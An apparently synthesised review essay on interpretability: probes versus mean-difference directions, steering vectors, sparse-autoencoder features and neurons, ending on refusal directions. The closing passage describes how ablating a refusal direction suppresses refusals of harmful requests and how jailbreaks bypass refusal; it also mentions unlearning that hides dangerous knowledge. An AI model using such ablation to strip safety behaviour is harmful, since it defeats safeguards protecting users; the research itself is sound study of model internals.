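*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference with two terms from neuroimaging. The probe is a filter, the direction from which one can best read a concept, and the mean difference is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern. In the first example, the variances 1 and 9 turn (1, 1/9) back into (1, 1).

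The distinction also affects removal experiments like amnesic probing. If we remove the probe direction in the first example, the class means still differ by 0.88, and a new probe can reach an AUROC of about 0.58. If we remove the mean difference instead, the classes have the same mean and no linear probe can do better than chance. Fel and colleagues show that this holds in general. Removing a single probe direction can therefore leave information that the model still uses, which would make the model seem to rely on the concept less than it does.

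Fel and colleagues conclude that people should use the pattern to stop a model from relying on a concept. They tested this on an image model that had to classify birds without relying on the background, and results improved steadily as they moved from the filter towards the pattern. Their argument assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the contrasting examples.

However, whether the mean difference steers best depends on g, the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the residual stream, and the algebra does not determine g. If g is (1, 1) in the first example, a push of length 1 changes the behaviour by 1.41 along the mean difference and by 1.10 along the probe. But if later layers depend only on the first coordinate, so that g is (1, 0), the same push changes it by 0.71 along the mean difference and by 0.99 along the probe. Only an experiment can show which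 case is closer to a real model.

### Between the probe and the mean difference

Two well-known studies of truthfulness had already compared the two ends: *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) by Li and colleagues, which steered models towards truthful answers, and *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) by Marks and Tegmark, on how models represent true and false statements. Both found that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that such comparisons test only two directions, each at a chosen strength. They instead tested a whole family of directions between the two:

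w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the Fisher discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-coordinate example τ is 5, so the direction is (1, 0.43) at λ = τ and (1, 0.86) at λ = 10τ. (The λI term is also a practical necessity. Σ has thousands of rows, and estimating it from fewer examples than that leaves it without an inverse. For the same reason, the small-λ end in a real model is not exactly the Fisher discriminant.)

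Sadeghi and Becker used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they took 817 questions that invite common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, with answers labelled true or false. For sentiment, they took 2,000 Yelp reviews. They measured detection by AUROC on held-out texts. They measured steering towards truthfulness by how much the true answer gained in log-likelihood over the strongest false one, and steering of sentiment by how much more likely words such as "great" became relative to words such as "terrible".

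A direction could seem to steer well because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how far each intervention shifted the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, then compared all directions at the same average shift. This keeps the side effect equal on neutral text, but it may differ on the questions and reviews.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. The table's last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ, which is near the best probe, as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

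| Concept | Model | Best λ for detecting | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
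| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In Gemma, the most extreme case, the mean difference for truthfulness barely separates true from false answers (AUROC 0.60) but still steers the model.

The result for sentiment was weaker. The best sentiment probes steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56 per cent better than the mean difference. Much of this seems to arise because Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on prompts containing only the first 24 words, followed by "Overall, the experience was". When they used the same texts for both, the sentiment directions near the best probe steered much more weakly. The advantage of the intermediate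 direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

With matched texts as a control, the best direction for detecting a concept still differed from the best one for steering in all six combinations. But this control also produced the 1.30 in the table, where a direction near Gemma's best truthfulness probe steered better than the mean difference. The mean difference had lost about two thirds of its effect when the researchers dropped an instruction from the prompt. So the mean difference is not always the best direction for steering.

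Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all. The gap also appeared when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same level of side effects. This is good evidence that the gap isn't specific to one layer or one way of steering.

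They also tested the simple explanation that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The limit on side effects let the researchers push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along these directions, which is not enough to make up for the low cosines. Predictions from this explanation correlated with the measured steering curves at 0.91 or higher in every case, but they were clearly too low for Gemma, so other parts of a push can also steer.

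A third concept showed a smaller gap. Sadeghi and Becker computed directions that separate questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts from questions it answered correctly at least once. They steered the models towards "unknown" and measured the share of uncertain wrong answers that turned into "I don't know". In Llama, this share rose by 44 percentage points with the mean difference and by 32 with the best probe. The increases were 30 and 28 points in Qwen, and 18 with both methods in Gemma.

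The two kinds of direction also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's on neutral text. A steering vector can go directly through this map because it represents a change in the activations. A probe has to go through the transpose of the reverse map, from the second model to the first, because its score should stay the same. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

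That could mean that models agree more about how to read a concept than about how to change it, but the evidence is fairly weak. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. AUROC also has a ceiling, which makes a damaged probe look better than it is. On a scale without a ceiling, probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent of their performance and did better than steering in nine cases. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, because they fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

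The main finding is less general than the 59 combinations suggest. All the truthfulness results come from one dataset, and a change in likelihood does not necessarily change the model's answer. The probes were also computed from a formula rather than by training. A trained classifier would approach the same direction with enough well-behaved data, but with few examples and thousands of dimensions it can arrive at a different one.

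### Conflicting instructions, output language and yes/no answers

A study of conflicting instructions found the same gap with a different behaviour. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) that contradicted the user's request, for example by asking for plain text when the user wanted JSON, a data format. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of such conflicts. The researchers tried to predict which side would win from the activation at the last token of the prompt, using three directions computed from the same data. Their best balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for the two outcomes, were 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for a logistic regression probe and 0.97 for a direction they call "IID mass-mean". (A classifier that knew only which conflict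 it was and how the prompt was worded reached 0.80.)

The IID mass-mean direction is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance, with only a tiny λ, so it belongs at the probe end of Sadeghi and Becker's family. On the four conflicts used for steering, it separated the two outcomes better than any other direction tested, but it was a poor steering vector. It raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt only from 13.2 to 15.6 per cent, and it caused refusals and repetition. Both studies therefore indicate that the best detector need not be the best steering vector. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain mean difference, so their results are no evidence that it would have done better.

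An average of four logistic regression probes, one for each conflict, did work. It raised the rate to 53 per cent, so a direction made from probes can steer well. At a slightly lower strength, the average reached 39.5 per cent, while the individual probes reached 11 to 26 per cent. Perhaps averaging keeps what the four conflicts have in common and cancels what is specific to each. The researchers tested each conflict both ways round, and in two of the eight cases the model still almost never followed the system prompt.

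The same direction can both detect and change a model's output language. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav found the 150 directions along which activations varied most and picked the one that best separated two languages. Adding this direction at layer 18 of Qwen3.5 2B made 99.4 per cent of the characters in its output Chinese, against 2.7 per cent for a random vector of the same size. It also turned English into Chinese in 24.5 per cent of cases, against 11.2 per cent for a vector of matched size along the difference between the two languages' mean activations, and Chinese into English in 47.5 per cent, against 25.2 per cent.

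This is consistent with the algebra. The Fisher discriminant gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, whereas Srivastav searched only among those directions. Multiplying one of them by the overall covariance matrix changes only its length, so when it is used as a filter, its pattern points in the same direction. Language affects so much of the activation that it may suit this method unusually well. Srivastav also matched the pushes for size but not for side effects, and made this comparison in only one model.

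Removing the language direction gave a different result from adding it. Removing it in the early and middle layers of Qwen3.5 2B left the share of Chinese characters close to its normal 89 per cent. The share fell sharply only at the last layer, to 17.6 per cent. The model apparently has other ways to represent which language it is using, so a direction can be enough to change a behaviour without being necessary for it.

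Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found nearly the reverse. They asked eight models yes/no questions about cause and effect in which the stated evidence contradicted common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence with at least 96.9 per cent accuracy in every model, but the models gave that answer only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

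Ding and Zhang compared how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model responded to 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in which event was the cause. Removing the direction for the answer from a late layer shrank the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts in a pair by 96 per cent. But pushing along this direction changed the accuracy of its yes/no answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57 per cent of the model's wrong answers.

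The model may not use this direction. Ding and Zhang also tried LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to read the answer while changing the activations as little as possible. It shrank the difference by only 22 per cent, so much of the larger effect may come from something else that lies along the same direction. They also acknowledge that their labels were partly confounded with the format of the questions.

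The same model's score also depended on the answer format. It scored 98.8 per cent when choosing between two causal arrows labelled A and B, but 26.3 per cent when answering yes or no. The information was available in both cases, but the model expressed it reliably only in the first. Whether a model "uses" what a probe reads can therefore depend on the question, and a steering test with one kind of prompt may miss that use.

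### Before tracing a circuit for a direction

A circuit researcher who is given a direction for a concept should first ask how it was computed. A mean difference is a sensible starting point for finding the components that write the concept into the residual stream, because it is exactly the sum of their average contributions. A probe's score can also be split into contributions, but some of the probe's weights may only cancel noise. In the example with weights (1, −0.8), a component that writes only to the second coordinate contributes nothing to the average gap between the classes. Its contribution could still be large on a single text, so a researcher who traced the score on a few prompts might add it to the circuit by mistake. If only the probe is available, multiplying it by the covariance of the activations turns it back into a pattern.

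Neither direction identifies which later components read the concept. Finding them requires the gradient of the behaviour, or patching experiments that follow the effect through later layers.

Dictionary features need the same care. Fel and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder's encoder acts as a filter and its decoder as a pattern, so it makes sense to compare probes with encoder rows and mean differences with decoder columns. Comparing a probe with a decoder column mixes the two roles and can produce a low cosine similarity even if both methods have found the same concept.

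In the instruction-conflict study, the mean difference and its covariance-corrected version had an average absolute cosine of 0.022 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the chance level is about 0.016. Yet both came from the same activations and labels. A low cosine between a probe and a circuit feature is therefore poor evidence that top-down and bottom-up methods disagree.

Tiwari and colleagues decomposed a truth probe in this way, using Gemma 2 9B and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the features by how closely each decoder column aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though that is more than the two or so expected by chance.

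Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked highly only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for random ones. This comparison favoured the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also narrower on held-out statements, at 12.2 per cent against 8.5. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features mattered most. When the researchers also took account of how active each feature was, the 16 they selected changed 17.6 per cent of answers, nearly three times as many as the 16 best aligned with the probe. This is consistent with the algebra, since a probe's weights alone do not show how much the activations vary along each direction.

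A probe may also accurately detect a feature that the model does not need for its task, which could lead researchers to look for a circuit that does not matter. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied transformers that process sequences of brackets, where researchers can work out the correct mechanism exactly. Probes of the activations could read how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were in the nested structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

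## Whether steering vectors break down into the model's own units

If circuit analysis and representation-level methods find the same features, it should be possible to write a steering vector as a short sum of units that the model itself uses. With dictionary features as the units, the sum would be

v ≈ Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and nearly all the coefficients cᵢ are zero. Some sum of this kind almost always exists. A dictionary with 16,384 entries has far more directions than it needs to reach every point in a stream of 2,304 dimensions, so it can reproduce a random vector too. The test is whether a few terms are enough and whether those terms have anything to do with the concept.

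### Feeding a steering vector to a sparse autoencoder

The obvious way to find the coefficients is to run v through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, as if v were an activation. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) reviews some of the odd results from early attempts. One team found both relevant and irrelevant features in its steering vectors, and removing the irrelevant ones sometimes made the vectors work better. Another team rebuilt steering vectors from their features, and the rebuilt vectors were much worse at tasks such as translating English into Spanish.

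To find out why, Mayne and colleagues computed a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to be corrected, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They used 340 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, one with the corrigible answer and one with the other answer. The vector was the mean difference in activations at layer 14. As a control, they also ran the zero vector through the encoder. It contains no information, so a sound method should yield no features.

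| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | outside the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | outside the top five | 11.84 |

The corrigibility vector and the zero vector share four of their top five features, at almost the same strengths. The encoder computes ReLU(Eh + b), so when h is zero only the bias b is left, and the last column of the table is the encoder's bias. The corrigibility vector contributed only about 6 of the 95 points for feature 4888. The exception is feature 12695, whose strength for the zero vector was at most 10.74, so the corrigibility vector must have raised it by at least 11.9. The top five features therefore mostly reflect the autoencoder's bias rather than corrigibility.

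Part of the trouble is that the steering vector is much shorter than a real activation, so the bias swamps it. But making the vector longer does not help, because it also lacks something that all real activations have. Write c for the part of the activation that is there whatever the text. For a feature with encoder row r and bias b,

r · h + b = (r · c + b) + r · (h − c)

Training sets the bias so that the bracket is close to zero on average. For feature 4888, ordinary activations are strongly negative along the feature's direction, and a large positive bias cancels this out. A steering vector is the difference between two activations, so the subtraction removes c and leaves nothing to offset the bias. Multiplying v by ten makes r · v ten times larger but does not restore r · c.

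The other problem is the sign of the coefficients. If the autoencoder describes the two average activations as Dz₊ and Dz₋, then the steering vector is

v = D(z₊ − z₋)

All the strengths in z₊ and z₋ are zero or positive, but their difference can be negative. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. The encoder can only give these features a strength of zero, which makes them look irrelevant.

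The autoencoder can also replace relevant features with irrelevant ones. Feature 14004 was active on the prompts without corrigibility and inactive on the others, so the steering vector points away from it. The autoencoder gave it a strength of zero and instead activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts. The two features have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so moving 1 unit away from the first also moves 0.82 units towards the second.

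These failures are therefore poor evidence that top-down directions and dictionary features disagree. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the autoencoder separately on activations with and without the concept, then subtracting one set of feature strengths from the other. The autoencoder would receive only real activations, and coefficients could be negative, but the result would include errors from both reconstructions.

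Another method, gradient pursuit, keeps the dictionary but discards the encoder. It searches directly for a few columns of D that add up to v, so the bias no longer matters. But when two columns point in nearly opposite directions, subtracting one fits almost as well as adding the other. Subtracting feature 14004 and adding feature 3517, for example, give similar fits but describe v quite differently.

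### A dictionary trained on steering vectors

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a new autoencoder on the activation differences themselves. They contrasted answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions, and unsafe answers with safe ones. For each token in the first set of texts, they found the token in the second set with the most similar activation and subtracted one activation from the other. The two activations should have much in common because of the token itself, so the difference should mostly reflect the context. The autoencoder's dictionary has just 16 entries, with four active at a time on average.

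To find out what an entry meant, they steered the model with it and had a language model compare the steered answers with the ordinary ones. Other language models then removed entries that were off topic, hard to describe or redundant, which left between two and seven of the 16. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the medical contrast produced entries for cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and diseases. The unsafe contrast produced entries for topics such as hacking and propaganda, but also one for claiming that a request is illegal or unethical, which is the opposite of what one would expect in a vector for unsafe answers.

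Hiramatsu and colleagues mainly tested whether an entry had the same effect whatever the model was asked to do. They had a language model name the most prominent concept that steering had added to each of 128 answers, then measured how similar these names were to each other. On average, the entries were more consistent than the mean difference in seven of the eight combinations of contrast, model and layer. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the entries for unsafe answers averaged 0.55 and the mean difference scored 0.19. The exception was a layer of Qwen where the mean difference also had a narrow effect, mostly producing text about cyberattacks.

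Some of this improvement came from the filtering, which also made randomly chosen differences more consistent, though in most settings less so than the dictionary entries. Language models named the entries, filtered them and extracted the concepts for scoring, with no human labels to check them against.

The method avoids the problems that Mayne and colleagues found. The autoencoder learns its bias from differences, so a missing constant component no longer matters. The strengths still cannot be negative, but a dictionary trained on differences can contain an entry that points away from a feature, which has the same effect as a negative strength.

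However, it does not test whether a steering vector breaks down into the model's own units. An ordinary dictionary is learned from the model's activations on all sorts of text, so finding its features in a steering vector would connect two independent findings. The 16 entries come from the same contrasting texts as the steering vector, which makes them smaller steering vectors, and someone would still have to show that the model uses them. They also need not add up to the mean difference. One token in the second set can be the nearest match for many tokens in the first, so the average of the paired differences can differ from the difference between the averages.

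Singular value decomposition, a simpler method, did about as well. It finds the directions that account for as much of the differences as possible, without encouraging only a few to be active at once. Its average consistency was higher in five of the eight combinations, but it often found different concepts from the autoencoder. At a late layer of Llama, the autoencoder's entries for unsafe answers were about disruption, emotional manipulation, hacking and explosives, while the only surviving direction from singular value decomposition corresponded to the word "online". Hiramatsu and colleagues accept that the decomposition is not unique.

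Even a correct decomposition might not explain what a steering vector does. Hewitt trained two vectors that each worked well for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. This could not happen with very small vectors, whose effects simply add, but steering usually takes larger ones. The result shows that knowing what each part does on its own is not always enough to predict what their sum does. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary vectors, because Hewitt trained these two to behave this way.

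### Dictionary features against probes and mean differences

One can also skip the decomposition and compare single features with the directions that top-down researchers compute. If a dictionary contains the model's feature for a concept, that feature should detect the concept and steer the model towards it about as well as a mean difference does.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published labels of dictionary features, so each should have had a matching feature. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection tests also included misleading texts, which used a word related to the concept in another sense.

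To test steering, the researchers steered the models towards the concept as the models responded to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
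|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Dictionary features did worse than mean differences at both tasks, and prompting the model to include the concept steered it far better than either. All the scores for adding a fixed vector are low. Answers steered with a mean difference averaged 0.239. Every nonzero score is at least 1, so at least three quarters of these answers failed completely in some respect.

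Much of the gap in detection came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionaries contained features that tracked most of the concepts, though often under a different label. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, however. Similarly, the probes matched the mean difference at detecting concepts but steered less than half as well.

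The detection scores also provide little evidence about abstract concepts. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to detect most of these concepts. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss higher-level ideas.

ReFT-r1 trains a single direction to both detect a concept and steer the model toward it. It matched the best detectors and steered more than twice as well as the mean difference. So one direction may be good at both tasks even if the best detector and the best steering vector differ, at least for concepts as concrete as these.

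In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested dictionary features for detection by training classifiers on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. Classifiers built on dictionary features sometimes beat ordinary classifiers on individual datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers and choosing the best for each dataset did not consistently improve the results.

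Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests they had not been trained on. Classifiers using a few dictionary features from sparse autoencoders could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

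A dictionary may have the right features even if it performs worse than a probe. If a model represents harmful intent with thirty separate features, a probe that can use every dimension will outperform the best single feature, though both may be accurate. The DeepMind result is harder to explain this way because adding more features did not fix the problem on new requests. This suggests the dictionary had lost some of the information the probe was using.

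The best reply is *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which argues that *AxBench* underrated dictionary features for steering because researchers had picked the wrong ones. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from eleven question-and-answer forums on Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. They dropped tags with too little data and features that scored poorly on a measure of how directly a feature affects the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

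Features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA does in *AxBench*, though less well than prompting. But the two studies set different tasks. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and needed a feature for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the features that worked and leave out tags for which nothing did. Their result shows that some dictionary features are good steering vectors, but not that a researcher will find one for a particular concept.

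Measuring each feature's effect on the output is probably important here. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues picked features by how well they detected a concept, and this did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen also considered each feature's effect on the output and got much stronger steering, though they changed other things too. Similarly, in the Anthropic experiment on similar-looking features, the words that a feature favoured were a better guide to steering than the texts that activated it.

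### Neurons as small steering vectors

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers thought individual neurons were too hard to understand. Several groups returned to neurons in the autumn of 2026. Neurons are part of the original model, so using them does not require training a second network or worrying about what that network has left out.

In most current models, a neuron has two input vectors, r and s, and one output vector, w. Its activation is

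a = SiLU(r · h) × (s · h),  where SiLU(x) = xσ(x)

and it adds aw to the residual stream. The first factor acts as a gate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. If r · h is 4 and s · h is −3, the activation is about −11.8 and the neuron pushes hard along −w. If r · h is −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.2.

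A context-gated steering vector of this kind can therefore push in either direction, depending on the text. Shone and Dunlap report that, for the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John", the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds the name by pushing along −w.

Neurons also give the question about steering vectors a form that researchers can count. At a given layer, neuron i contributes Δaᵢwᵢ to the mean difference v, where Δaᵢ is its average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. With g again the gradient of the behaviour, the neuron's share of the effect of a small push along v is

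shareᵢ = Δaᵢ (g · wᵢ) / (g · v)

The shares of all the earlier neurons, the attention heads and the embedding add up to 100 per cent, though some can be negative. If fifty neurons with relevant meanings had a combined share of 80 per cent, the vector would break down well into neurons.

Before doing this count, we need to know whether wᵢ means anything. The usual objection was that neurons respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what neurons add to the stream, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Both findings can be true, because a neuron like the "John" neuron can have two unrelated triggers but add only one thing.

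A steering vector v is a sum of neurons' outputs, so a neuron matters for what it adds. These outputs come from many layers, but earlier research had suggested that representations change from one layer to the next. If so, the same vector might mean one thing at layer 5 and another at layer 20. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.

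They also studied how models recall facts, and usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented something related to that fact. A direction for a fact may therefore break down into many readable parts. That would be a longer sum than the strongest version of convergence predicts, but far from an arbitrary mixture.

Tigges and colleagues studied the neurons of Qwen3.6 35B in more detail. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the others.

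Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random passage with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a random passage seldom has anything to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that they could have undone. It worked best when the neuron was strongly active, which is also when the neuron mattered most.

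These results are much better than those from a few years ago. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an automated project at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. Cammarata attributes the change to both better tools and newer models, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable.

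There is also some evidence that dictionary features and neurons are often the same thing. According to a summary by Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly reproduced neurons the model already had. If that holds widely, the two bottom-up units largely match, and a steering vector that breaks down into one should also break down into the other.

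### How chosen neurons compare with trained tools

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons directly as detectors and steering vectors. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activated each one most, an automatic description of it, and a reading of its output vector.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods. By contrast, dictionary features in *AxBench* steered worse than mean differences, but the two studies used different models and tests. Shone and Dunlap also considered what each neuron writes, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for dictionary features, whereas Wu and colleagues chose features by their labels or by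 how well they detected the concept.

It makes sense that neurons would be better at steering than at detection. A trained classifier can combine information from the whole activation and cancel noise, while a single neuron has only its two input vectors and also serves another function in the model. For steering, a neuron's output vector has an advantage because later layers were trained while the neuron was shifting their inputs in exactly that direction.

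That advantage is smaller when the push is much larger than usual. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, contains Qwen3 8B's answers to "Who are you?" when the model was pushed along the output vector of each of its 442,368 neurons, once in each direction. In 34,220 of the 884,736 answers, or about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including, for one neuron, a smallpox virus.

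The pushes started at 1.25 times the length of a typical residual stream vector and were reduced, to as little as 0.5 times, when the answers became incoherent. They were also applied regardless of the text, which bypasses the gate. The smallpox answer shows that the neuron's output vector can have this effect at an extreme strength, but not that the neuron has anything to do with how the model normally describes itself. Interpreting the 4 per cent figure further requires knowing how often random vectors of the same length produce a false identity.

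### What readable neurons have explained so far

The main objection to the return to neurons is that one could understand every part of a model and still be unable to explain its behaviour. So far, the clearest explanations built from neurons concern simple tasks.

The best examples come from Transluce. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from dictionary features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. In a task where the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, the paper identified small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing these groups changed the answer.

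Both tasks have a single right answer and a mechanism that people could guess in advance. Researchers build steering vectors for concepts like honesty and sycophancy, which have neither. A vector for honesty may well also come mainly from a hundred readable neurons, but success with verbs is weak evidence that it does.

inneratom-ai gives a reason to expect larger numbers, since bigger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. The same post questions how sparse the model studied by Tigges and colleagues really is. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left alone another expert that is active on every token. Counting that one as well, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model still needed 12 per cent of them for the same accuracy.

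The experts may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. The model sends each token only to certain experts, so each expert's neurons receive a limited range of text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own choice of experts. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The post does not include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

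Neurons also account for only part of a steering vector, because attention heads add to the residual stream as well. The findings about neurons do not make the heads' outputs easier to interpret. If a concept reaches the last token mainly through heads that copy it from earlier in the text, most of the vector at that position may come from heads.

Some newer work goes beyond simple tasks. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and to study "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. This is a useful finding about a complicated behaviour, but comparing a model before and after training is easier than explaining a behaviour from scratch, because the researcher only has to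 account for what changed.

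## Refusing harmful requests and declining to answer

Chat models refuse some requests as harmful and decline some questions because they lack the answer. Researchers have applied both circuit analysis and representation-level methods to these behaviours more than to any other, so these behaviours are the best test of whether the methods find the same features.

### From one refusal direction to several

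The top-down account of refusal began in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, credits them with showing that a single direction controls refusal. Removing this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Much of the later work on refusal, including bottom-up work, starts from this direction.

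The model refuses the harmful instructions but not the harmless ones, so the difference between its mean activations on the two groups can mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025 by taking a harmfulness direction from the instruction itself and a refusal direction from the tokens after it. They found that the two directions had separate effects. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, suppressed refusal even though the activations still represented the request as harmful.

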